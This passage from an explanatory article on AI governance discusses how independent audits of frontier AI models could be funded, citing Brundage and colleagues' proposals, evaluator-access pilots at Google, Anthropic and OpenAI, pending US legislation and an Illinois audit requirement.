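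The proposals can be combined. For example, a government could collect a levy, assign private testers and use its own staff for back-checks, while insurers use the results to set prices. There would still be too few experts and no pass mark.

### Little progress on payment

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to developers paying their auditors. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy or some combination of these. It could also come from businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. A bank that relies on a model has good reason to want an accurate report on it, but would also be happy to let another bank pay, so this option probably needs a way to share the cost.

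Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They call for urgent work on the question, and for a public-interest body to audit the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting.

By late November 2026, AI testers had gained more access, but little had changed in how they were paid. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, the organisation Brundage leads, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let evaluators into their companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly despite supporting pooled funding, and Transluce works at OpenAI unpaid. In October, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field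 still needed "a viable business model". The FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal official to supervise IVOs, has not passed. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, but the developers will choose the auditors.
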